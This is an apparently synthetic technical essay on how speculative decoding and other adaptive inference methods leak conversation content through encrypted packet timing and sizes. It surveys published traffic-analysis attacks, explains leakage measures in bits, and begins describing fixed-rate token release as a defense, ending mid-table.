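# Defenses against timing leaks from adaptive language model inference: fixed-rate release, padding and aggregation

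## How faster inference makes response timing depend on content

Inference means running a trained language model to answer a request. Companies that offer such models over the internet encrypt the traffic, so someone on the network path, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, cannot read the questions or answers. They can still see the timing and length of each packet. Both now depend on the content of the reply, because providers speed up their models with methods that use less computation on predictable text than on surprising text. An observer who records only times and sizes can therefore learn something about a conversation. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

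To stop or reduce the leak, providers can send output at fixed intervals, release it in groups, pad packets to hide their size, round response times up to a few permitted values, or turn off the speed-ups for customers with sensitive data. All of these add delay or use more bandwidth or computing capacity, and most don't stop the leak completely. How the leak arises determines what a defense has to hide.

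### From one token at a time to several

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token requires a full run of the model, and each run takes all the earlier tokens as input, so the runs cannot overlap and K tokens take K serial runs (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*). Because a long answer can take many seconds, the large providers stream replies, sending each piece as soon as it exists so that the user can read the beginning while the model works on the rest. The timing of the network traffic therefore reflects the pace of the model's work.

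Faster inference does not necessarily leak information through response timing. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example, speeds up easy and hard text alike, and Carlini and Nasr (2024) count that method as harmless in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*. Leaks can arise when a method speeds up some tokens more than others.

Speculative decoding is the most important of them. It exploits an asymmetry in the hardware: a large model can check several proposed tokens in a single run for little more than the cost of producing one. A cheap predictor, often a much smaller model, first drafts a handful of tokens in sequence. The main model then reads the whole draft in one run, the verification step, and computes its own probability for every drafted token. Working from left to right, the server accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability

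$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

where $p(x)$ is the main model's probability for that token and $q(x)$ the predictor's. If the main model finds the token at least as likely as the predictor did, the token always passes. If the predictor gave it 0.8 and the main model only 0.6, it passes three times in four. At the first rejection the server discards the rest of the draft, since those tokens continued a text that no longer exists, and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$. If the whole draft passes, the main model adds one further token of its own.

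A verification step on a draft of $\gamma$ tokens yields between one and $\gamma + 1$ tokens. In an example from *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026), a six-token draft yields seven tokens if all six pass, two if only the first passes, and one if none pass.

The accept-and-replace rule leaves the main model's output distribution unchanged, which is much of the method's appeal. Leviathan and his co-authors made T5-XXL, a large translation and summarization model, two to three times faster with identical outputs. Using two-token drafts on Gemma 4 E4B, a small current model, Sah measured speed-ups of 1.91 to 2.19 times and a median yield of roughly 2.4 to 2.6 tokens per verification step. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that frontier models now ship with built-in drafting modules, and examines how many tokens a server should draft before each verification step. A server that varies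 this number with the text also varies how long its steps take, since longer drafts take longer to make.

The dependence on content enters through acceptance. Suppose the predictor drafts four tokens and each passes with the same probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The expected yield of one step is then

$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3 + \alpha^4,$$

which comes to about three tokens for $\alpha = 0.74$ and about two for $\alpha = 0.52$. A reply full of stock phrases sits nearer the first figure and a reply full of rare names or unusual numbers nearer the second. Real drafts also do better in some stretches of a reply than in others. It is this sequence of yields, more than the average, that makes a reply recognizable.

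Early exit shortens some runs of the model, though each run still produces one token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and for an easy token the prediction often settles well before the last layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applied early exit to text generation by measuring confidence for each token at intermediate layers. When the confidence is high enough, the model stops there and emits its prediction. If layers take equal time, a token that exits a 32-layer model at layer 12 takes a little over a third of the time of one that passes through every layer.

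There is less direct evidence that methods of this kind leak over the network. The most similar method in Carlini and Nasr's survey of speed-ups is Mixture of Depths, which skips layers for some tokens. They had no public code to attack, so they judged it vulnerable based on its algorithm. *GATEBLEED* (2025) recovered early-exit decisions, but through the processor's power management rather than network traffic.

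### What remains visible through encryption

Encryption of web traffic preserves length almost exactly. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as the size of the plaintext plus a small constant. Together with a clock, that gives an observer five signals for every reply:

- the gaps between packets, which follow the duration of the model's runs;
- the size of each packet, which grows with the number of tokens in it and with their length in characters;
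- the number of packets;
- the time to first token, meaning the delay between the request and the first piece of the reply;
- the total time, which is the time to first token plus all the gaps.

The whole record of times and sizes for one reply is its trace.

Some of this information leaks even without speculative decoding or early exit. A server that sends each token in its own packet reveals the token's length in characters, however the token was generated. McDonald and Bar Or recount that earlier researchers reconstructed plausible sentences from such lengths. Total time tracks the number of tokens in the reply, which can differ systematically between languages. The time to first token also leaks information because many providers cache the processed opening of earlier prompts, so a prompt with the same opening gets its answer sooner. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) studies how one customer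 can detect another's prompts this way. Speculative decoding adds another timing pattern, spread over the whole reply.

The pattern is also easy to observe. Classical timing attacks have to resolve differences of microseconds, but a language model often takes a sizeable fraction of a second to generate a single token, and differences on that scale remain measurable over the internet.

### Two replies of equal length

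In this example, a server drafts four tokens at a time and verifies each draft in a 40 ms step, so each step yields one to five tokens. The server produces two replies of 24 tokens each. The times below run from the start of the first step. The packet sizes assume that each token is sent in a 150-byte wrapper, close to the size Carlini and Nasr found in traffic from Anthropic's Claude 3.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
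|---|---|---|
| Tokens from each step | 5, 1, 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 |
| Total tokens | 24 | 24 |
| Verification steps | 8 | 12 |
| Total time | 320 ms | 480 ms |
| Tokens delivered after 120 ms | 10 | 4 |
| Bytes per packet, one packet per step | 750, 150, 600, 300, 750, 150, 450, 450 | 150, 300, 150, 450, 300, 600, 150, 300, 150, 450, 300, 300 |
| Total bytes | 3,600 | 3,600 |

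The two replies have the same length in tokens and in bytes, and the same time to first token, 40 ms, but an observer can immediately tell them apart from the rest of the trace.

The difference between the replies appears in packet sizes or in packet timing, depending on how the server groups tokens into packets. If the server sends one packet per verification step, packets are 40 ms apart in both replies and their sizes vary with the number of tokens. If it sends one packet per token, every packet is 150 bytes long and the timing varies instead. Reply A then begins with a burst of five packets, a single packet 40 ms later, and then a burst of four, while reply B begins with one, two and one. Either way, the observer can recover the number of tokens that each step produced. Evening out the gaps on the first server, or the sizes on the second, gives no protection because these are already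 uniform. Even if a provider hid the number of tokens from each step, the observer could still see that reply A took eight steps and 320 ms, while reply B took twelve steps and 480 ms.

With early exit, harder tokens take longer to generate, so the timing leaks information that packet sizes do not.

### How much attackers have learned from undefended systems

Most of what researchers know about the defenses comes from three experimental settings. In each, they also measured the leak without a defense. These baselines differ considerably in what the attacker tries to guess and which signal the attacker uses.

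Carlini and Nasr, of Google DeepMind, studied attacks that use the gaps between packets. In their formal version, a user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message with some property or one without it. The attacker sees the timestamps of the reply and wins by guessing correctly more than half the time. In practice, they tested the attack on five published speed-up methods, including speculative decoding, running on their own server behind an encrypted connection. The attacker first queried the same system about a hundred times with each of two prompts, fitted a statistical model to the gaps, and then classified new traffic. The attack distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers in order from a request for 50 random numbers nearly every time. This is about the easiest possible test, because random numbers are much harder for a draft model to predict than consecutive ones. A harder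 test used whole conversations about either medical symptoms or programming, with simulated users who kept replying. By the end of the conversations, the attack identified the topic correctly 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method.

Carlini and Nasr then tested commercial systems, where they could not know which speed-ups were running. OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 answered easy and hard questions equally fast. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from the following winter were about 10% faster on easy questions than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy questions. The attack became more successful with each version. Even on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tested, the attack identified with 94.7% accuracy which of the two counting prompts a user had sent.

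For Claude 3 Opus, packet gaps alone gave only 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps did not match the timing of individual tokens. But packet sizes fell into distinct clusters, one for each number of tokens. Carlini and Nasr used them to work out how many tokens each packet held and reconstruct the timing of each token, which raised accuracy to 100%. This is the situation of replies A and B on a real service, and an evaluation of timing alone would have rated it nearly secure.

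On the ChatGPT website, where the data was noisier and the classifier had only one message to work with, a small neural network that used gaps and sizes together distinguished medical from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified which of ten languages a story was in about half the time. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 traffic stayed accurate for about a month and then fell to chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, while classifiers trained on Claude traffic stayed accurate for the whole month of the test. Attackers therefore have to keep retraining their classifiers, which takes effort but would hardly stop them.

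Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, studied packet sizes instead, and only for speculative decoding. In their scenario, a user asks a medical chatbot one of 50 questions about diseases, such as what causes shingles, and the attacker tries to identify the question. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. They tested four schemes that draw drafts from different sources: BiLD uses a smaller model, LADE reuses word sequences from the model's own computation, EAGLE predicts from the model's internal features, and REST looks up continuations in a store of earlier conversations, part of which a paying user can also extract. The attacker records up to 30 traces of each question in advance and trains a classifier on them.

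The results depend heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At low temperature, the same question gets much the same answer every time, so the trace is also much the same.

| Scheme | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

Packet size only approximates the number of tokens, with a correlation of 0.747 in a sample reply, but the attack does not need exact counts. It worked about as well on 50 questions that all began "What are the symptoms of", so it does not depend on differences in the form of the question, but it does depend on knowing the questions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the original wording and tested on paraphrases, accuracy dropped to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for LADE and BiLD, the other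 two schemes in that test. These rates are still ten to twenty times that of blind guessing, and they are probably more realistic for a chatbot that accepts free text.

The EAGLE figures come from a more realistic setup, with the client more than 1,500 miles from a rented server running vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. On this server, at temperature 0.3, Wei and colleagues identified the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from the gaps between packets. They conclude that packet sizes are the more reliable signal because network congestion disturbs timing but doesn't change sizes.

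Those two numbers are not cleanly comparable. Wei and colleagues modified vLLM to send tokens from the same step in separate packets, as the services that Carlini and Nasr had attacked did. They then built the size trace by adding up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 ms of each other, so the size signal also depended on coarse timing. Another figure, 6.4% for gaps under heavy server load, comes from simulated delays. The 14.4% figure is seven times chance, which is too high for a provider to ignore. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, classifies the attack as traffic analysis that uses timing among other channels, which seems right.

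Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that works out from a trace both how long each token is and whether a speed-up produced it. They used it to infer private attributes of users in medical and financial applications, with 71% to 92% accuracy on vLLM and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

*Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025 by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, describes the attack closest to mass surveillance. The attacker watches many conversations and tries to flag the few that touch a chosen subject. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 phrasings of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three types of classifier on packet sizes, on the gaps between packets and on both, and held back a fifth of the phrasings for testing. The models included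 OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 family, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek's R1.

McDonald and Bar Or report results as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the subject, and recall is the share of conversations on the subject that the attacker flags. An attacker who flags only the clearest cases gets high precision but low recall. Flagging less certain cases as well raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarizes performance across all these settings. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at 50%.

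Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%, and the lowest, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored 71.2%. The scores depended mostly on sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone reached 100% and gaps alone no more than 64.3%. But this varied by service. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, the best classifier using gaps scored 83.4%, compared with 78.5% for the best one using sizes. With Claude 3 Haiku, one classifier scored 80.1% on sizes, 80.0% on gaps and 91.2% on both together, so each signal contained information that the other lacked.

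In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or project that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an attacker could still identify 20% of those conversations on 17 of the models with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. This figure deserves some caution because it means that no false alarm occurred in a fairly small sample. For even half of the alarms to be genuine at that recall, there could be only one false alarm per 50,000 innocent conversations, and the experiment had fewer than 12,000 innocent questions in all. For several models, projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, which is the drop that one false alarm among some 2,300 test questions would cause. The AUPRC scores do not depend on this extrapolation.

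The newest hosted models in these tests date from 2025, and some of the services have changed since. McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced countermeasures between August and October of that year. Their scores therefore apply to those services without any deliberate defense and cannot be used to infer what an observer would see today.

The leak still appears in newer experiments. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, run on their own machines. They sorted the prompts into six categories, such as code generation, mathematical reasoning and summarization, and tested a classifier only on prompts it had never seen. Using only the reply traffic, the classifier identified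 the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Timing alone gave 55.4% and packet size alone 49.1%. Removing size from the full set of features lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and removing timing lowered it by 7.3. The experiment did not isolate speculative decoding, and Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the leak to the structure of the replies and the pace of generation in general. An observer would therefore still learn something from the traffic of a server that did not use speculative decoding.

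## How the remaining leak is measured in bits

Attack results are hard to compare when the attackers had different numbers of answers to choose from. Telling medical from programming questions 79% of the time and picking the right question out of 50 for 27% of replies are both successes, but the percentages do not show which traces leaked more. Information theory has a common unit for this, the bit. One bit halves a set of equally likely candidates, so identifying one of 50 equally likely questions takes $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. Bits can also measure the residual leak, which is what an observer can still learn once a defense is in place.

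Several ways of counting the bits are in use, and for one published result they give figures that differ by a factor of about a hundred. In the formulas below, $X$ is the secret, such as the user's question, and $Y$ is the trace. The probability of a secret $x$ before the observer sees anything is $p(x)$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ produces the trace $y$.

### Counting the possible traces

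The simplest measure ignores the attacker altogether. If a server can produce only $N$ distinguishable traces, one trace reveals at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* contains a short proof (*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015)). A trace cannot carry more information about a secret than there is uncertainty about the trace itself, and that uncertainty peaks at $\log_2 N$, when all $N$ traces are equally likely. If every reply looks the same, $N$ is 1 and the leak is zero.

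Reply B, the 24-token reply in the earlier example, took twelve verification steps of one to five tokens each. There are $5^{12}$ such sequences, about 244 million, so the trace reveals at most

$$\log_2 5^{12} = 12 \times 2.32 = 27.9 \text{ bits.}$$

This assumes that every step takes exactly 40 ms, so the timing adds no information, and that there are always twelve steps. If replies can take anywhere from one to twelve steps, the limit rises to 28.2 bits. Either figure is about five times the number of bits needed to identify one of 50 questions, so the bound does not rule out that an observer could identify the question. If the provider hides how many tokens each step produced, the observer sees only the number of steps. A 24-token reply takes between 5 and 24 steps, which leaves 20 possibilities and at most 4.3 bits.

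The bound holds against every attacker, whatever their training data or computing power. But it is useful only when few traces are possible, so a defense must first restrict times and sizes to a few values. On an undefended server, an observer who can time a gap of up to one second to the nearest millisecond can distinguish 1,000 values, or about 10 bits, in that gap alone.

### Average uncertainty and the best single guess

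The bound says how much a trace could reveal. Mutual information describes how much it does reveal on average. It starts from the uncertainty about the secret, its entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

Mutual information is the average amount by which the trace reduces this uncertainty,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen the trace.

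Min-entropy leakage considers only the observer's best single guess:

$$L(X;Y) = \log_2 \frac{\sum_y \max_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{\max_x p(x)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the observer's best guess is right with the trace, and the denominator is the chance without it. A one-bit leak doubles the observer's chance, and a three-bit leak multiplies it by eight.

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ greatly for the same program. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that compares an input with a random 64-bit password and reports whether they match. They almost never do, so the mutual information is about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits. The min-entropy leakage is one bit, because the chance of guessing the password in one try doubles from 1 in $2^{64}$ to 2 in $2^{64}$. That chance is still tiny, so min-entropy leakage means little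 without the observer's initial chance of guessing correctly.

Mutual information can also make a leak look less serious than it is. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, describes a secret that takes one value half the time and is otherwise spread over many rare values. If a trace leaves one question with half the probability and a million rare questions sharing the other half, about 11 bits of uncertainty remain, yet the observer's first guess is right half the time. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) accordingly recommends mutual information for channels that people use many times and min-entropy leakage for an adversary who gets one observation or a few. Min-entropy leakage therefore suits the case of someone watching a single chatbot reply.

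Both measures depend on how common each secret is, which a provider may not know. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the worst case:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the password check it is one bit, which the program would leak if a match and a mismatch were equally likely. The corresponding worst case for a single guess is

$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x),$$

which Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, call maximal leakage. It is never smaller than capacity and never larger than $\log_2 N$. When all secrets are equally likely, it equals the min-entropy leakage.

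Wu and colleagues argue that capacity is the wrong worst case for side channels. Capacity measures how much a cooperating sender and receiver could communicate reliably, but an attacker can benefit just by guessing better than before. In their study of decryption times for RSA, a standard encryption method, both mutual information and capacity were clearly lower than the attacker's actual gain in guessing. A provider that wants to guarantee a limit on this gain should therefore prefer maximal leakage, or the cruder counting bound.

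The counting bound, capacity and maximal leakage are guarantees if they follow from the rules of the defense, for example from a list of every response time the server can use. Capacity and maximal leakage are estimates if they are calculated from recorded traffic. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage are also estimates in practice, because their exact values require the full distribution of traces for every secret, and researchers usually have only the success rate of one attack.

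### Converting accuracy into bits

This conversion works well for the experiments of Wei and colleagues because each of their 50 medical questions appeared equally often in the test. The table covers two of the speculative decoding schemes they tested, REST and LADE. The two right-hand columns give the least leakage consistent with each accuracy.

| Server | Correct guesses | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
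|---|---|---|---|
| REST, no defense | 100% | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| REST, tokens released in groups | 52% | 4.70 | 1.95 |
| REST, random padding | 27.2% | 3.77 | 0.71 |
| LADE, random padding | 3.6% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| REST, padding to a constant size | 2% | 0 | 0 |

In the 52% row, the trace raises the attacker's chance of a correct guess from one in 50, or 2%, to 52%. That is an increase by a factor of $0.52 / 0.02 = 26$, so the leak is $\log_2 26 = 4.70$ bits.

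The mutual information comes from Fano's inequality. If the attacker is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $M$ candidates, then

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2(M-1),$$

where $h_2(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. To see why, imagine telling the attacker the answer in two stages. Saying whether the guess was right takes $h_2(\varepsilon)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, naming the right question among the other $M-1$ takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ more. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.48 and $M$ is 50, so the remaining uncertainty is at most

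$$0.999 + 0.48 \times 5.615 = 3.694 \text{ bits.}$$

The attacker started with 5.644 bits of uncertainty, so the trace must have supplied at least 1.95.

The two results differ so much because accuracy doesn't measure what the attacker knows when the guess is wrong. One server's traces might point to the right question 52% of the time and otherwise to a random wrong one. After a wrong guess, the other 49 questions are equally plausible, and the mutual information is 1.95 bits. On a second server, 48 of the questions might form 24 pairs with identical traces, while the other two have traces of their own. The attacker can identify those two with certainty and must guess between two questions otherwise. This again gives 52% accuracy, but the mutual information is 4.68 bits. Min-entropy leakage is 4.70 bits for both servers. Fano's inequality gives the lowest mutual information consistent with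 the accuracy, which is the first server's 1.95 bits.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Carlini and Nasr told two topics apart with 79% accuracy for GPT-4, which converts to at least 0.66 bits of min-entropy leakage and 0.26 bits of mutual information if the topics were equally common. The padded LADE server does worse on min-entropy leakage, at 0.85 bits, but far better on mutual information, at 0.01 bits. An attacker facing that server is right 3.6% of the time, which is nearly double the chance of a correct blind guess, but still learns very little.

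Small test sets add uncertainty to these estimates. Wei and colleagues tested five new traces of each question, 250 in all, so 3.6% is nine correct guesses, where chance would give five. Guessing at random would produce nine or more about 7% of the time, so the true leak may well be zero rather than 0.85 bits. The 27.2% result is much more reliable, and its 68 correct guesses correspond to roughly 3.4 to 4.0 bits.

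### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

These conversions give only a minimum, because a better attacker could extract more from the same traces. Wei and colleagues applied two classifiers to the same packet sizes from a server running EAGLE, another of the schemes they tested, at temperature 0.6. A Gaussian mixture model, the type of classifier that Carlini and Nasr had used, identified 7.2% of the questions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified 65.6%. These rates correspond to 1.85 and 5.04 bits of min-entropy leakage, so someone who had tried only the first classifier would have missed more than three bits. In tests on the other schemes, a neural network also did worse than the random forest, because the researchers had at most 1,500 traces to train it on. An attacker with more traces might get a different result.

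Defenses for web browsing have failed in this way. WTF-PAD, which adds padding in the pauses between bursts of traffic, seemed effective until a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting broke it, as *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) recounts. The information was in the padded traffic even before an attack could extract it. Constant-size padding makes all packets the same size, so their sizes reveal nothing, although their timing and number can still leak information. This is a better argument for the defense than the 2% in the last row of the table, which does not prove by itself that the padding leaks nothing.

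AUPRC, the score that McDonald and Bar Or use, cannot be converted into bits. It summarizes a classifier's performance across many decision thresholds, and it depends on how common the chosen subject is in the test data. Two classifiers with the same AUPRC can also make different mistakes. A drop from 98% to 93% under a defense therefore does not correspond to any particular number of bits removed.

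A single setting can be converted to bits if the share of conversations on the subject is known. In McDonald and Bar Or's money laundering projection, with one conversation in 10,000 on the subject, 20% recall and no false alarms, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits per conversation. Min-entropy leakage is even smaller, about 0.00003 bits, because "not about money laundering" was already a nearly perfect guess. But these averages also hide how much the attacker learns about a flagged conversation, whose probability of being about money laundering rises from one in 10,000 to certainty. When the secret is rare, a provider should look at the attacker's precision and recall as well as the bits.

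### What the bits are about

The trace of reply B can reveal at most 27.9 bits about anything, but most attackers want something narrower, such as the user's disease. Wu and colleagues describe a chain from a secret to an intermediate value to the output that the attacker sees. In speculative decoding, the question influences the sequence of yields, and the defense turns that sequence into a trace. Information can only be lost along this chain, so the trace cannot reveal more about the question than it reveals about the yields. If there are only 50 equally likely questions, the trace also cannot reveal more than 5.64 bits about which one the user asked.

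A trace can contain many bits that are useless to a particular attacker because they reflect the model's random choices rather than the question. The attack on EAGLE, for example, lost accuracy at higher temperatures, where the traces still varied but more of the variation came from those random choices.

A defense that removes 90% of the bits in a trace may still leave the one bit that reveals whether a test result was positive. A provider also cannot know which secret an attacker is after. Wu and colleagues point out that in internet telephony, the sizes of encrypted packets may reveal the words, the speaker or the language. Maximal leakage does not require the provider to choose a secret, because it measures the leak for the secret that leaks most.

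The size of the leak also depends on what the attacker already knows. *NIFuzz* (2025) analyzes a small program with four possible outputs, and so a capacity of two bits. The mutual information between the output and the secret is about 0.0013 bits, but it rises to 0.5 bits for an observer who also knows the program's public input. For a chatbot, the public input might be standard instructions that the provider places before every question.

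### How leaks add up over many requests

Guarantees for single requests accumulate. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, study an attacker who sends requests to a shared server and uses the time to first token to find out what another customer's prompt contained. If each request has a capacity of at most $C$ bits, then $k$ requests reveal at most $kC$ bits, even if the attacker chooses each one in light of the earlier results. Combining this with Fano's inequality gives the number of requests an attacker needs at minimum:

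$$k \ge \frac{H(X) - h_2(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2(M-1)}{C}.$$

Suppose a defense limits the leak to half a bit per reply, and a patient keeps asking about the same disease, one of 50 that are equally likely. An observer needs at least four replies to guess the disease correctly 52% of the time, and at least twelve to be certain. A limit that seems strict for one reply may therefore protect a secret that stays the same for no more than one long conversation. If the patient asks about a new, unrelated disease each time, the observer gets at most half a bit about each.

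The size of $C$ depends on how finely the attacker can measure the delay. Learning whether the server had cached the start of a prompt gives the attacker at most one bit. But Yan and Zhang note that the exact delay also shows how much of the prompt matched, which can reveal on the order of $\log_2 L$ bits for a prompt of $L$ tokens, or about ten bits for 1,000 tokens.

The total leak is at most $kC$ and can be far lower. Rakotonirina and Köpf, in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, compare two programs that handle a secret binary key. The running time of the first program depends only on how many ones the key contains, so the attacker learns that number from the first measurement and nothing from later ones. The running time of the second depends on how many digits of the key differ from an input the attacker chooses, so the attacker can work out the whole key by varying the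 input.

Observing more language model traffic may or may not reveal more information. If the model always gives the same answer to a question and the defense always treats it the same way, repeating the question produces the same trace and reveals nothing new. Follow-up questions produce new traces. Random padding also changes each time, so an observer can average it out over repeated replies. Multiplying a worst-case figure by the number of observations can greatly overestimate the total leak. In an example from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), ten identical channels side by side leak 0.13 bits of min-entropy, while the bound based on their worst case is 4.1 bits.

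### Who reports bits

Papers on language model traffic mostly report how well an attack worked. Wei and colleagues give accuracy before and after each defense, and McDonald and Bar Or give AUPRC. *NetEcho* (2025), which presents an attack on streamed conversations, scores traces by how well an attacker can recover the topic. Yan and Zhang reason about leakage in bits, but their defense concerns cached prompts, not the pace of a streamed reply. They also test it by how well attacks succeed.

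Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, review a 2018 experiment on 100 websites visited through the anonymity network Tor. No single feature of the traffic revealed more than 3.45 bits about which site a user had visited, but all the features together revealed about 6.6 of the possible 6.64 bits. They also prove that some leakage is inevitable in systems that limit how far the traffic can depart from its natural pattern. The proof doesn't cover defenses that add enough delay and padding to exceed that limit.

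The same three researchers estimated mutual information for Tor traffic from 95 websites in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026). They reduced each trace to three numbers: the share of incoming packets, the average gap between packets, and how often the direction changed. They sorted each number into one of five bins and counted how often each combination occurred for each site. The total was 0.87 bits without a defense and 0.46 with FRONT, a defense that injects dummy packets. Nearly all of the reduction came from packet direction. The part that only timing revealed was 0.018 bits without FRONT and 0.021 with it (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027).

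These estimates are useful for comparing defenses but are a poor guide to the total leak. When Liu and colleagues used 20 bins instead of five, their estimate for the share of incoming packets rose from 0.64 to 1.14 bits on the same undefended traffic. They report that website attacks in similar tests reach 91% to 98% accuracy. With 95 equally likely sites, 91% accuracy implies a leak of at least 5.5 bits by Fano's inequality, more than six times their total. Their three summary numbers evidently omit most of the information that a good classifier uses.

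*Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by using two estimators, one based on hand-picked features and one based on a neural network's learned summary of each trace. It takes the larger result as the best available approximation and uses it to look for cases where current classifiers extract less information than the traffic contains. Neither estimator comes with a confidence interval, so a small difference between two defenses could be due to chance.

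## The case for sending tokens on a fixed schedule

Fixed-rate release aims to give every reply the same packet gaps and packet sizes, so that a provider does not have to estimate how much they reveal. The gateway, the server component between the model and the network, sends one message of constant size at a fixed interval that the provider sets in advance. An observer who records a thousand replies sees the same gap and size throughout, so better classifiers and more training data don't help. Random padding and random delays can't guarantee this, because they add noise to the original pattern without removing it.

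The idea of sending data on a fixed schedule is much older than language models. *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Fu, Graham and colleagues, 2003) bases it on Shannon's theory of perfect secrecy. If every flow of real data maps to one predefined pattern, someone who sees only the pattern learns nothing about the data.

### Clock, queue and dummies

The gateway keeps a queue of finished tokens for each reply.

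1. When the model completes a verification step, the gateway adds the new tokens to the end of the queue.
2. At each tick, it takes one token from the front. If the queue is empty, it makes a dummy, a message that the user's software will throw away.
3. It pads the message to the fixed size, encrypts it and sends it.
4. It stops once the model has finished and the queue is empty.

The model generates tokens at full speed regardless of the release schedule and then moves on to other requests, so speculative decoding still saves computing capacity even when the user sees no speed-up.

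The dummies are necessary because a token cannot leave before it exists. *Isonomy* (2026), a defense for servers that cache the openings of prompts, separates the time $Y$ at which the first token is ready from the time $Z$ at which the gateway releases it, with $Z \ge Y$. It also gives an exact measure of how well a release rule works. Take two situations that an attacker wants to tell apart, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the release time in each. The total variation distance between them,

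$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|,$$

is the largest advantage that any classifier can gain from one release time. With an exact clock, this distance is zero for every gap.

### The two replies on a 20 ms clock

Suppose the server in the earlier example ticks every 20 ms, starting at 40 ms, when the first verification step ends. Reply A's first step yields five tokens, and from then on the gateway always has a token ready to send. The reply takes 24 ticks and ends at 500 ms, 180 ms after the model finished it. Reply B's first step yields one token. The gateway sends it at once, has nothing to send at 60 ms, and so sends a dummy. It runs out again at 140 ms and sends another dummy. Reply B takes 26 ticks and ends at 540 ms, only 60 ms after the model finished it.

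The fixed schedule delays the faster reply more. The average token waits 98 ms in reply A's queue and 36 ms in reply B's, because speculative decoding had sped up reply A more and the schedule removes most of that gain.

The gaps and sizes are now identical, but reply A still stops two ticks sooner. The number of possible traces limits how much a trace can reveal. There are about six million ways to produce 24 tokens in steps of one to five, so without a defense the trace of a 24-token reply reveals at most 22.5 bits. On the 20 ms clock, such a reply takes between 24 and 47 ticks, which leaves 24 possible traces and at most 4.6 bits. An observer who doesn't know the length in tokens still sees only the number of ticks, so a service that allows up to 4,096 ticks leaks at most 12 bits per reply. To hide the end time as well, a provider has to round it up, which is a separate defense with its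 own drawbacks.

The interval affects the end time too.

| Tick interval | Dummies in A | A ends | Dummies in B | B ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule | – | 320 ms | – | 480 ms |
| 10 ms | 7 | 340 ms | 22 | 490 ms |
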